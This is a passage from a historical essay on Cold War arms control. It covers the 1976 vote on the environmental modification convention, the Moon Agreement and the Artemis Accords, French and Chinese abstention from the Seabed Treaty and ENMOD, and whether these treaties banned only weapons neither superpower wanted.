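| Vote on Finland's resolution first | 59 | 31 | 30 |
| Adopt Finland's resolution | 89 | 11 | 25 |
| Take no further action on Mexico's resolution | 49 | 42 | 35 |

India proposed the first motion alone and the third with Finland. The Indian delegate, Mishra, had done much to find compromises in the working group, and Martin thanked him for it.

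A week later Mexico's delegate, Marín Bosch, told the full Assembly that the superpowers had won through irregular manoeuvres and an "intense campaign" for votes. In the United Nations' *96th Plenary Meeting* (1976), he noted that 59 delegations had voted for the first motion, while 61 had opposed it or abstained. On the third vote, he counted 49 in favour and 77 opposed or abstaining. He concluded that a great majority would have preferred more time to study the text.

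He counted every abstention as support for Mexico, which the votes do not show. His better evidence was the difference between the second and third votes. Many governments were willing to approve the convention but not to block a vote on delaying it. Romania was one of them. It voted for the convention but, according to United Nations records, told the First Committee that the lack of a comprehensive ban was a "grave deficiency".

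Bolivia defended the text as good though imperfect, and said later amendments and review conferences could improve it. The Assembly then approved it on 10 December. Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia voted against. Four countries that had opposed it in the First Committee, including Peru, abstained. The UNODA voting record lists another twelve members as not voting, among them China, which had denounced the superpowers' disarmament proposals.

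### Did the vote divide North from South?

Juda saw the negotiation as a sign that the North-South division, already familiar elsewhere in world politics, was becoming more evident in disarmament. The vote supports this view, since all but three of the 38 states that voted against the convention or abstained were developing countries. The exceptions were Albania, France and New Zealand. The United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side, along with nearly all their allies.

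The vote did not closely follow the North–South line. About 60 of the 96 votes in favour came from developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Indonesia. Opposition was strongest in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 15 of the 24 states that voted did not support the convention. Most developing countries in Asia supported it. The dispute over the text had not followed the North–South line closely either, since the Netherlands wanted a total ban while India and Brazil were prepared to accept the threshold.

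Mexico's leadership probably explains the regional pattern better than a general conflict between rich and poor. Juda's reading explains the resentment behind the vote more convincingly. Many developing countries thought the superpowers were offering them a treaty about hypothetical weapons while making little progress on nuclear ones. Even Nigeria and Egypt, which voted in favour, had doubted that the subject deserved high priority.

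### The convention since 1976

The convention opened for signature in Geneva on 18 May 1977, according to UNODA. The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and neither removed the threshold. The committee of experts seems never to have met.

The 1992 conference confirmed that the convention covers herbicides if a state uses them to upset the ecological balance of a region and the effects exceed the threshold. The American delegation had given Britain the same answer in 1976. The conference's statement clarified the ban but did not extend it.

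The convention still has only 78 parties. Argentina joined in 1987. Kuwait and Panama voted against the convention but later joined it. Mexico has still not joined.

The convention now comes up in debates about climate engineering, such as proposals to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying would fit the definition in Article II because it would deliberately change the atmosphere, and its effects would easily exceed the threshold. But Article I bans only hostile use, and Article III protects peaceful use. A government that sprayed particles to reduce global warming would not violate the convention merely because rainfall declined in another country.

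In 1976 Bolivia's delegate, Gutiérrez, argued for a wider reading, under which a civilian project could become hostile, and so fall under the ban, if it did enough damage to a neighbour. The negotiating record is evidence against this reading. The Soviet delegation had explained that Article I excluded techniques "not designed to cause destruction, damage or injury", and the working group had refused to add rules on liability for peaceful projects. Those rules would have been the most useful part of the convention for a country worried about climate engineering.

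Such a country could still use two of the 1976 additions if it was a party. It could ask other parties for scientific information under Article III and request a meeting of the committee of experts to examine a problem related to the convention's objectives. Neither step would require another party to stop a peaceful project.

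## The Moon Agreement of 1979: a space treaty the superpowers did not lead

The UN committee that produced the Outer Space Treaty later wrote the Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979. Much of the two treaties' content overlaps, but the Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed it.

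Both superpowers submitted drafts, bargained over the text of the Moon Agreement for years and sponsored the resolution that adopted it. But they never agreed on a common text in private, and an Austrian delegate wrote the compromise that ended the talks.

### Drafts from Buenos Aires and Moscow

Aldo Armando Cocca, Argentina's delegate to the Legal Subcommittee, submitted the first draft on 23 June 1970. It covered only the natural resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies, and declared them the common heritage of mankind, as Pardo had proposed for the seabed. According to Tuerk's *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"* (2009), Cocca had already told the Subcommittee in 1967, before Pardo's speech, that outer space was the common property of mankind.

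Under Cocca's draft, all peoples would benefit from these resources. The division would take account of developing countries' needs and the rights of whoever did the work. Egypt, India and the United States supported the proposal.

The Soviet foreign minister sent a different draft to the UN Secretary-General on 4 June 1971. It prohibited force and hostile acts on the Moon, or from the Moon against the Earth, and repeated the existing ban on weapons of mass destruction there. Under the draft, nobody could own the Moon's surface or subsoil. It did not mention common heritage, according to UNOOSA, and had no rules on mining.

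The Soviet text also applied only to the Moon, and the American delegation objected that it left out other celestial bodies. In 1966 the Soviet Union had wanted the wider treaty and the United States the narrower one. The negotiators settled the question only in 1979, when they extended the agreement to every other body in the solar system except the Earth. Separate rules for a particular body can replace the agreement there.

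### The dispute over resources

A working group of the Legal Subcommittee prepared a full draft in 1972, with brackets around the wording that delegates still disputed. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, notes that most provisions were uncontroversial in substance. Delegates then argued mainly about scope and resources.

Developing countries thought the Moon's resources should be treated like those of the deep seabed. They wanted an international authority to control mining on behalf of mankind, and a ban on mining until there were rules for it. The Soviet Union refused to carry principles from the law of the sea into space law. It would accept only the Outer Space Treaty's vaguer statement that exploration is the "province of all mankind".

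The United States was more concerned about a moratorium on mining. In 1972 it proposed that the parties meet to negotiate a system for sharing benefits once a third of them reported that mining had begun or was likely within two years. Until then, anyone could use the resources freely.

| | India, Egypt and other developing countries | United States | Soviet Union | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
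| Common heritage | Yes | Supported Argentina's draft in 1970 | No | Yes, as defined by the agreement itself |
| Mining before there are rules | No | Yes | Wanted no provisions on commercial mining | No explicit moratorium |
| International control | An authority like the one planned for the seabed | A later meeting to agree on sharing benefits | None | A regime to be negotiated later |

*SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study from the Space Studies Institute, counted almost thirty drafts on resources between 1972 and April 1978, and about fifteen on scope. For most of that time, delegates to the law-of-the-sea conference were arguing over the same principle. Governments therefore had reason to fear that a concession in one negotiation would weaken their position in the other.

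Helmut Tuerk, Austria's delegate to the Subcommittee, offered a compromise in 1978. His text called the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but specified that the principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". The Soviet Union could accept this without endorsing common heritage as a general rule of space law. The text also put off designing a mining regime until one was needed, and developing countries stopped insisting on a moratorium.

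Tuerk was a negotiator describing his own success, but Mayer also credits the Austrian draft with producing consensus. According to UNOOSA, Austria had put forward an earlier draft in 1973, so it was involved before the final deadlock.

The Outer Space Committee approved the text by consensus, with neither superpower objecting, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979. The United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon and other celestial bodies* lists 34 sponsors of the draft resolution, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Only nine of the 34 are parties to the agreement today.

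### What Article 11 promises

Article 11 prohibits national claims to the Moon and bars any state, organisation or person from owning its surface, subsurface or natural resources "in place". American negotiators read "in place" as allowing a company to own minerals once it had extracted them. A separate article lets parties collect samples and use lunar materials to support their missions.

The parties undertake to set up an international regime for mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Article 11 gives this regime four purposes:

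- developing the resources in a safe and orderly way
- managing them rationally
- expanding opportunities to use them
- sharing the benefits equitably among the parties

In dividing the benefits, the parties must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. The article does not specify how much weight each group gets. It creates no authority, sets no fees and does not define when mining is "about to become feasible".

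A third of the parties can request a conference to review the agreement and consider setting up the mining regime, but no such conference has met. The agreement's vagueness about the regime made the text easier to adopt, but it left mining companies unable to tell what they would owe, or to whom.

### Why the superpowers did not join

The United States never signed the Moon Agreement, and no president submitted it to the Senate. Opponents had defeated it before it reached that stage. People often say that the Senate rejected the agreement, but the Senate never voted on it.

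The best-known opponent was the L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build permanent settlements in space. It argued that nobody would invest in lunar industry if an international body might later control the mines or take a share of the proceeds. The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked for the US government on the law-of-the-sea talks. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also told the State Department they opposed the agreement.

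Another Senate committee, responsible for commerce and science, examined the agreement more closely. In a 1980 Senate hearing record, Howard Cannon of Nevada listed three studies the committee had commissioned in late 1979, one by the space law expert Eilene Galloway and two by research offices of Congress. Despite this review, the Carter administration left office in January 1981 without signing the agreement.

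Mayer writes that the L5 Society and others "successfully opposed ratification". The society probably deserves only part of the credit. American mining companies were already fighting the common heritage principle in the law-of-the-sea talks. The Reagan administration refused to sign the 1982 convention because of its seabed mining rules, so it was unlikely to accept a promise to negotiate similar rules for the Moon.

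The Foreign Relations Committee had interpreted away the benefits clause of the Outer Space Treaty. It could not easily have done the same with Article 11, because that article committed the parties to create a regime and named the sharing of benefits as one of the regime's purposes.

The Soviet government's reasons are less certain, since no published Soviet document explains them. The likeliest is its long opposition to the common heritage principle. It could let the Assembly adopt the text without being bound by it, but joining would have obliged it to negotiate a mining regime that the United States, its only rival in lunar exploration, had avoided. Most of the military rules it wanted for the Moon were already in the Outer Space Treaty.

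### The parties and the Artemis Accords

The agreement needed ratification by any five states to enter into force. Austria was the fifth, after the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile and the Netherlands, and the agreement took effect on 11 July 1984. Tuerk recalls that the number was low because its supporters expected the agreement's rules to apply to every state, whether or not it joined. Some governments now question whether the agreement belongs on the same level as the other space treaties.

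The United Nations, as depositary, lists 17 parties. France, Guatemala, India and Romania have signed but not ratified. Armenia was the last state to join, in January 2018. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon and other celestial bodies* also includes Colombia, apparently by mistake, since Colombia is not on the UN list.

Saudi Arabia joined the agreement in 2012 and gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, effective a year later. No state had previously left any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. The UN's notice gives no reason. Finnigan (2023), in an opinion piece that welcomed the withdrawal, suggested Article 11 as a possible cause and noted that Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords six months earlier.

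In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other parts of space. The Accords are not legally binding, and according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), they cover only civil activities by governments. They differ sharply from the Moon Agreement on resources. Under the Accords, mining does not in itself count as a national claim, and signatories do not promise to share the benefits through an international regime.

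On 19 October 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Signing the Accords does not require a government to leave the Moon Agreement. Austria signed in 2024 (AIP, *US Artemis Accords Hit 50 Signatories in 2024*, 2024) and Türkiye in August 2026 (NASA, 2026), and both are still parties to the agreement, so the Accords alone cannot explain the Saudi withdrawal.

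The regime promised in Article 11 still does not exist. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that the Legal Subcommittee is instead working on recommended principles for space resources. In April 2026 the American delegate told the Subcommittee that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues in space, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

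### Leadership, resources or timing?

The committee's other treaties are the best comparison, because much the same group of states negotiated them by consensus. The figures are as of 1 January 2025 and come from UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

| Treaty | Year opened for signature | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 116 |
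| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | 100 |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | 100 |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | 76 |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 17 |

Later treaties have fewer parties, but the drop after 1975 is far too large to be part of that trend. The Registration Convention, which requires states to give the UN details of what they launch, is a good test of whether superpower leadership mattered. France and Canada supplied its early drafts, yet both superpowers joined it. A space treaty could therefore succeed without being based on a superpower draft, at least when it required states to provide little more than information.

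This makes the resource clause a better explanation of why the superpowers stayed out. Most of the agreement's other rules repeated or developed the Outer Space Treaty, which both had ratified. Mayer reports that most commentators blame the sharing of benefits. The phrase "common heritage" did not stop Washington from supporting Argentina's draft in 1970. Over the next decade, developing countries used the law-of-the-sea talks to tie the phrase to an international authority, and American opposition grew as the phrase's practical meaning became clearer.

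Most governments could accept common heritage in principle. About 170 parties have joined the law-of-the-sea convention, which applies it to the deep seabed, although many industrial countries joined only after the convention's mining rules were changed in 1994. The convention also gave coastal states large economic zones. The Moon Agreement offered most countries no comparable benefit, so they had little reason to join while the states able to reach the Moon stayed out.

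The superpowers' absence seems to have influenced their allies. Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany sponsored the resolution in 1979 but never signed the agreement. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland did not sign it either. Australia, Belgium and the Netherlands did join, which shows that American allies were free to do so. Leadership probably mattered more after adoption than during the drafting, since the superpowers helped to produce the text but did not set an example for their allies by joining.

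Tuerk favours timing as the explanation, arguing that enthusiasm for lunar resources faded soon after 1979. The last Apollo landing was in December 1972, and the last Soviet mission to bring back lunar soil was in August 1976. Nobody was planning to mine the Moon, so few governments had a reason to pursue ratification. But lack of interest cannot explain the campaign in Washington, whose organisers opposed the agreement because they expected space industry to develop.

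Lunar programmes have resumed, but the Moon Agreement has lost one party and gained none since 2020, while dozens of governments have signed the Artemis Accords. This suggests that the resource clause deterred governments more than fading interest in the Moon did. The comparison is not conclusive, because the Accords are not binding and are therefore easier to accept. Signing them also brings a government closer to the American lunar programme.

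## Why France and China stayed outside

France joined the Outer Space Treaty but never signed the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD. China joined all three, between 16 and 28 years after they opened for signature. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and both accused the superpowers of using disarmament talks to protect their lead. But France thought only the few governments with nuclear weapons should negotiate nuclear questions, while China wanted every country to take part.

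| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Signed in 1967, ratified on 5 August 1970 | Acceded on 30 December 1983 |
| Seabed Treaty | Abstained in the Assembly in 1970; never signed or acceded | Acceded on 28 February 1991 |
| ENMOD | Abstained in the Assembly in 1976; never signed or acceded | Did not vote in the Assembly in 1976; acceded on 8 June 2005 |

### The empty seat in Geneva

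France was active in disarmament talks during the 1950s. In October 1959 its delegate, Jules Moch, proposed starting disarmament with the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, such as missiles. Inspectors could still check whether states had destroyed these, but could no longer account for all the nuclear material. President Charles de Gaulle adopted the idea a few weeks later. In *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »* (1972), a mostly sympathetic study of French policy, Klein writes that the Soviet Union showed some interest, but that both superpowers preferred to manage the balance between them.

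When the Geneva disarmament committee opened in March 1962, France left its seat empty. The French government argued that nuclear disarmament should come first and that only the powers directly responsible could usefully negotiate it. In *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, a study of French archives, Hunt describes the empty seat as a protest against the presence of countries without nuclear weapons.

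De Gaulle gave a more practical reason at a press conference on 15 May 1962. He expected an agreement to stop nuclear tests, which would confirm the existing powers' monopoly and obstruct France's military plans. He also saw little chance of persuading the superpowers to disarm, and compared the committee to the chorus of old men in an ancient tragedy, who can only lament. In Le Monde, Moch called the decision to stay away a mistake.

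France had exploded its first bomb only in February 1960 and still needed to test. It refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when de Gaulle said that France would "not be diverted" from acquiring the weapons other powers had, according to Time's *Cold War*. His foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, argued that only France would have to give anything up. The three countries that wrote the treaty had already learned what they needed from tests in the atmosphere and could continue underground, while most other countries had nothing to test.

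### One treaty accepted, two refused

France nevertheless took part in the space talks. It supported extending the treaty to all of outer space and sided with the United States over tracking stations. France had launched its own satellite in November 1965, so it had an interest in rules on access to space and liability for damage. It was also an original party to the Antarctic Treaty and had no general objection to keeping weapons out of new places.

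France had doubts about a seabed treaty before there was a text. In a policy paper of August 1968, the French government questioned whether states could agree on a separate measure for the seabed, since it held that disarmament had to be treated as a whole. In November 1969 a French delegate, Chayet, told the UN Seabed Committee that the superpowers' draft was not a disarmament measure and that its verification rules were discriminatory.

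Another delegate, Mattéi, made three main objections in the First Committee on 9 November 1970:

- The treaty did not reserve the seabed exclusively for peaceful purposes.
- It took too little account of coastal states' need to defend the shallows off their coasts.
- It had no truly international system of verification.

Mattéi said France would prefer complete demilitarisation beyond a coastal zone in which each state could organise its own defence. He said this zone should extend over the shallows and be at least 12 miles wide. France abstained when the Assembly voted a month later.

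The first and third objections are hard to reconcile with France's ratification of the Outer Space Treaty three months before Mattéi spoke. That treaty does not reserve orbit for peaceful purposes either, and it gives no international body a right to inspect.

The objection about coastal defence was more specific to the seabed. The treaty banned only weapons of mass destruction, so France could still have put conventional defences in the shallows. Mattéi's point therefore makes most sense if France wanted to keep the option of placing nuclear weapons there, or to keep other countries' military equipment out.

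Several coastal states shared the second concern and joined anyway. Canada, India and Mexico declared that they could remove foreign weapons from their continental shelves, according to the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List*. West Germany replied that the Canadian and Indian declarations created no new rights, but both countries remained parties. France could have joined with a similar declaration.

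The records of the ENMOD debate show how France voted but not why. Finland's resolution opened the convention for signature, while Mexico's asked for more time. On 3 December 1976, France voted against giving Finland's resolution priority, then abstained on it and voted against shelving Mexico's, according to the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement* (1976). France apparently wanted governments to reconsider the text but did not object strongly enough to vote against it.

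France had shown similar restraint over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It could have vetoed a Security Council resolution that accompanied the treaty, but its foreign ministry pointed out in a note that most non-nuclear delegations wanted the project to succeed. Hunt adds that French officials hoped the treaty would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. France did not sign the treaty but promised to behave exactly like the countries that did.

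### China before and after 1971

The People's Republic of China had no part in writing the first two treaties, because the government in Taiwan held China's UN seat until October 1971. Taiwan's government signed the Seabed Treaty in China's name on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in February 1972, four months after losing the seat.

After its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China called for a summit of all countries to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. In June 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers. France, which had been suggesting talks among the nuclear powers since 1962, accepted at once, but China refused. It said that nuclear war concerned every country, so the nuclear powers had no right to settle the matter among themselves. It also wanted the superpowers to begin by promising never to use nuclear weapons, and to give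 up their foreign bases and withdraw the troops stationed there.

The Soviet Union then proposed a world disarmament conference, which seemed to answer the complaint about exclusion. China rejected the plan in November 1971, a month after entering the UN, because the plan had no clear aims and no measures to eliminate nuclear weapons. China's delegate, Qiao Guanhua, predicted that the conference would become a permanent club for idle talk. China did support a weaker compromise that asked governments for their views. Besides objecting to small meetings, China expected the superpowers to make concessions before any serious talks began.

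Chinese delegates were just as dismissive when the Assembly discussed the Soviet draft on environmental modification in 1974. Juda quotes one who called Soviet arms expansion "a reality while its talk on disarmament is a fraud".

In December 1976, China voted with France in the First Committee against giving Finland's resolution priority and against shelving Mexico's. It did not vote on Finland's resolution itself, almost certainly deliberately, since it took part in the votes immediately before and after. China thus helped the governments that wanted to delay the convention without taking a position on the text.

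China joined the UN Outer Space Committee in 1980 and the Outer Space Treaty on 30 December 1983, according to UNRCPD, the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. When it joined the Seabed Treaty in 1991, China declared that the treaty did not affect its rights over its territorial sea or the waters and seabed next to it, and that Taiwan's signature and ratification were "null and void". The United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement*, the official record of ENMOD's membership, lists China's accession in June 2005 with only a note extending it to Hong Kong and Macao.

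These formal statements do not explain why China joined the Seabed Treaty when it did. China probably joined as part of a wider decision to accept existing arms control treaties, since it also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later, in March 1992.

### Procedure, content or nuclear freedom

France's wish to keep building and testing nuclear weapons best explains why it rejected the test ban, and de Gaulle gave it as one of his reasons for avoiding Geneva. In 1967 Francis Perrin, high commissioner at the French atomic energy commission, described French opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an after-the-fact justification for the decision to build nuclear weapons.

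This explanation works less well for the Seabed Treaty and hardly at all for ENMOD. Neither treaty restricted French nuclear tests, missile submarines or aircraft. The Seabed Treaty would have required France to give up only the option of placing nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 miles from a coast, and there is little evidence that France wanted to do this.

China also protected its freedom to test. On 10 December 1976, the day the Assembly approved ENMOD, only China and Albania voted against a resolution calling for a complete end to nuclear tests. France abstained, but so did Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union (UN General Assembly, 1976). China did accept some limits on its nuclear weapons. In 1974 it ratified a protocol to the Latin American treaty, which countries in the region had written themselves. Under the protocol, nuclear powers promise not to use these weapons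 against the treaty's members (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined*, 2008).

France sometimes objected to the content of treaties for reasons other than its nuclear ambitions. In June 1972 it banned biological weapons by national law, so it was not trying to keep them, but it refused to sign the new convention against them. Its government complained that the convention lacked international verification and left chemical weapons for later. The content of the three treaties explains very little about why China stayed outside, because China eventually joined them all with their texts unchanged.

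France accepted the Outer Space Treaty but refused the Seabed and Environmental Modification treaties. The procedure was different, since only the two it refused came from the disarmament committee in Geneva. France did not object to every bargain between the superpowers. In 1969 it welcomed the American and Soviet talks on strategic weapons because they concerned those two countries' own forces. Limits on missile defences would also make it easier for French missiles to reach their targets.

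France complained that the superpowers used the Geneva committee to approve agreements meant for everyone. In October 1971 the French foreign minister told a senator that the American and Soviet co-chairmen controlled the committee, which had simply recorded their compromise on biological weapons. He said that only reform and Chinese participation could make the committee useful. But China would not join a body that the superpowers dominated, so France had set a condition that it could not meet alone.

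Procedure does not fully explain why France stayed outside the Seabed Treaty. The superpowers had also settled the hardest parts of the Outer Space Treaty in private, and most of the countries negotiating it had no nuclear weapons, yet France accepted it. It probably did so partly because that treaty was useful to a country with its own rockets and satellites, while the Seabed Treaty offered France much less.

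The reform of 1978 met both French conditions by ending the co-chairmanship and giving France and China places on the new committee. France took its seat in 1979 and China in 1980. France then reversed some of its earlier refusals, joining the biological weapons convention in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but it still did not join the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD. Objections to the old committee may explain why France refused these two treaties at first, but not why it has stayed out for decades since the reform. Most likely, later governments saw little to gain from joining.

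### The cost of their absence

All three treaties could enter into force without France or China, so neither could delay them by staying out. For the Outer Space Treaty, the main drawback was that China had no treaty obligation to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit between its first satellite launch in 1970 and its accession in 1983, though there is no sign that it planned to put any there.

France has stayed outside the Seabed Treaty for longer. The treaty does not bar France from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor or require it to answer questions about a suspicious installation.

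France has not accepted ENMOD's ban, and it lacks the ban's full protection because the convention protects only its parties. When the Netherlands ratified, however, it also promised to apply the ban to its dealings with countries outside the convention that respect the ban themselves.

Mampaey (2015) counted France and Israel as the only nuclear-armed states outside ENMOD, and found the French position awkward for the host of that year's UN climate conference. Opinio Juris' *ENMOD* (2026) points out that France is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not joined. As a non-party, France cannot ask for a meeting of the convention's committee of experts, but it can veto a Security Council investigation into whether a party has broken the ban.

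The absence of France and China probably damaged the Geneva committee more than it damaged the treaties. Without two of the five nuclear powers, the committee could not negotiate limits that all five would accept. In September 1971 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, proposed adding a co-chairman from a non-aligned state. Mexico, Yugoslavia and Romania called for reform the following spring, but the superpowers showed little interest. Klein reports that Canada and India were also cautious, because a hasty change might weaken the committee without bringing in France and China.

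## Did the treaties ban only what neither side wanted?

Like France and China, Alva Myrdal accused the superpowers of using disarmament talks to protect their lead. She headed Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and drew on twelve years of negotiations for her book *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She wrote that the two governments only seemed to struggle against each other. In a passage that Juda quotes, she described them as "dividing between them the responsibility of saying nyet and no" so that they could continue the arms race and trade small concessions in private.

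Many of these ideas were already in Myrdal's *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), a paper she presented in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb. According to the Kirkus review of *The Game of Disarmament*, she held the superpowers equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war, although she thought the United States had started the build-up.

Many governments shared her frustration. On 10 December 1976, the day it approved ENMOD, the General Assembly also deplored the "meagre achievements" of the 1970s, which it had named the Disarmament Decade. At the same session it passed a resolution, by 107 votes to 10 with 11 abstentions, criticising the "very high" limits that the superpowers had set on their nuclear arsenals. Both superpowers voted against it.

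The charge against the three treaties is that the superpowers gave up weapons they had no use for, kept the ones they relied on and took credit for disarmament. This could be true even if the banned weapons were possible to build. If neither side would have built them anyway, the treaties changed nothing, and they may have done harm by taking time and attention away from limiting nuclear tests and missiles.

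| | What the treaty banned | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; any military base on the Moon | Missiles that cross space on the way to a target; military satellites; conventional weapons in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, and their launchers, beyond 12 miles | Missile submarines; microphones for detecting submarines; a coastal state's own weapons inside the zone |
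| ENMOD | Hostile environmental modification with effects above the threshold | Modification below the threshold; research; use against countries outside the convention |

Almost everything armed forces were using at the time is in the right-hand column. The treaties also left room for new weapons. In September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it has offensive weapons in space, after putting one into orbit, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Rusland afviser planer om atombevæbnet satellit i rummet* (2026). Article IV does not forbid this if the weapon is conventional.

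The table supports only part of the charge, though. A treaty can leave a great deal unrestricted and still ban something a government wanted. Whether these treaties did so depends on how interested the armed forces were in what the middle column lists as banned.

### Bombs in orbit

American interest in orbital bombs had faded before the Outer Space Treaty. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began planning Dyna-Soar, a winged vehicle that might have photographed and bombed targets from space. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it in December 1963. By then the United States had said publicly that it had no plan to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

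There were good military reasons to prefer missiles in silos or submarines to bombs in orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over a given target only at certain times, needs a rocket to bring it down, is hard to repair, and could fall on the wrong country if it malfunctioned.

The Soviet Union found a use for orbit that avoided some of these problems. Its fractional orbital bombardment system, usually called FOBS, was a missile that put a nuclear warhead into a low orbit, then fired a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north. Its low path also made it harder for radar to detect early. However, FOBS carried a smaller warhead and was less accurate than an ordinary missile of the same size.

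The Soviet Union began testing a fractional orbital bombardment system in 1965 and continued through the treaty negotiations. On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing such a weapon. He said it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would complete less than one orbit and so would not be placed "in orbit". He also said the treaty did not prohibit tests without a nuclear warhead. The United States, he added, had considered a similar weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

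The ruling that fractional orbital missiles did not break the Outer Space Treaty was convenient for both governments. A finding that Moscow had broken the treaty within a month would have embarrassed the officials who had just persuaded the Senate to approve it. The ruling was also defensible, since American officials had never taken Article IV to cover missiles that only pass through space, and a fractional orbit falls between a missile's path and a satellite's. The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1969 and retired them in the early 1980s. The two countries specifically agreed to ban fractional orbital missiles in the 1979 SALT II agreement on strategic weapons, but it never entered into force.

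The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) complicates both sides of the argument. Myrdal's supporters could point out that Moscow kept the one orbital weapon it wanted and that Washington helped by reading the treaty narrowly. But Moscow built and deployed the system, so it clearly saw some military value in sending warheads through orbit, and the claim that nobody was interested is too simple. A warhead moving at orbital speed could in principle have stayed up longer. The treaty may have discouraged Soviet planners from extending the flights in this way, but it did not produce the fractional design, which they had chosen before the negotiations began.

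### Weapons on the ocean floor

Declassified records show much more about American thinking on the seabed. On 14 May 1968 the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who advised President Johnson on arms control, discussed a proposal to ban nuclear weapons there. General Wheeler asked his colleagues to consider the problems they might face in 20 years. He thought advances in Soviet weapons could make the ocean bottom a desirable place for American ones.

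William Foster, who headed the arms control agency, asked Wheeler which systems the Pentagon had in mind. According to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968), Wheeler listed four:

- ULM, a submarine carrying long-range missiles
- Turtle, a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom
- Sinbad, a three-part vessel whose middle section would stay on station while the ends carried crew and supplies
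- Rocksite, a set of tunnels for missiles in capsules

None of the four ideas was in the Pentagon's five-year programme. The Navy later developed the first, which became the Trident submarine, but the Seabed Treaty does not restrict submarines, and the kinds of weapon it banned were never built.

Civilian officials at the meeting doubted that the other systems would ever be worth building. A small experimental submarine, expected to reach 4,000 feet by 1969, had cost $60 million, and a weapons system would cost far more. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, worried that the weapons could be stolen or set off by accident. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called seabed deployment a futile and very expensive exercise, since both sides already had enough weapons to destroy each other.

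The Pentagon's civilian leaders accepted much of this. *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1968), sent in June, enclosed a memorandum to the president from Nitze's superior, Clark Clifford. Clifford reported that the agencies agreed the ban would not affect any weapon in current or projected Pentagon plans, and that most fixed systems at sea would cost more than submarines or land-based missiles. The agencies disagreed about whether the banned weapons might be useful later.

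This comes close to an official admission that the treaty would not require the United States to give up anything at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless opposed it, and still did when the Nixon administration took office. On 29 April 1969, Ware sent the new defense secretary a talking paper with the Chiefs' views attached (Ware, 1969, *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*). The paper advised him to argue that a treaty was not in the country's security interest. It described the need for seabed weapons as "a possibility" and based its objection on the risk to future programmes, not current ones.

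The Chiefs also argued that the United States would lose more than the Soviet Union by giving up the seabed. The Soviet Union had more land on which to hide missiles, while the United States had easier access to deep water and better marine technology. Nitze had said much the same in 1968, which suggests that the concern was more than reflexive.

In case the president wanted a treaty anyway, the Chiefs proposed the wording they thought would do least harm. The ban would cover only fixed weapons and begin three miles from the coast, and the treaty would not provide for inspection. Ware acknowledged that omitting inspection reversed a long-held American view that every arms control agreement should include it. The Chiefs explained that the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country and that the Soviet Union had little or nothing there to inspect.

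The American draft of May 1969 largely followed this wording. The military had failed to prevent a treaty, but it got most of what it wanted in the opening text. Washington later dropped the word "fixed", which ruled out vehicles that travel only along the bottom, such as some versions of Turtle. This was a real but small loss, and nobody had budgeted for the weapon.

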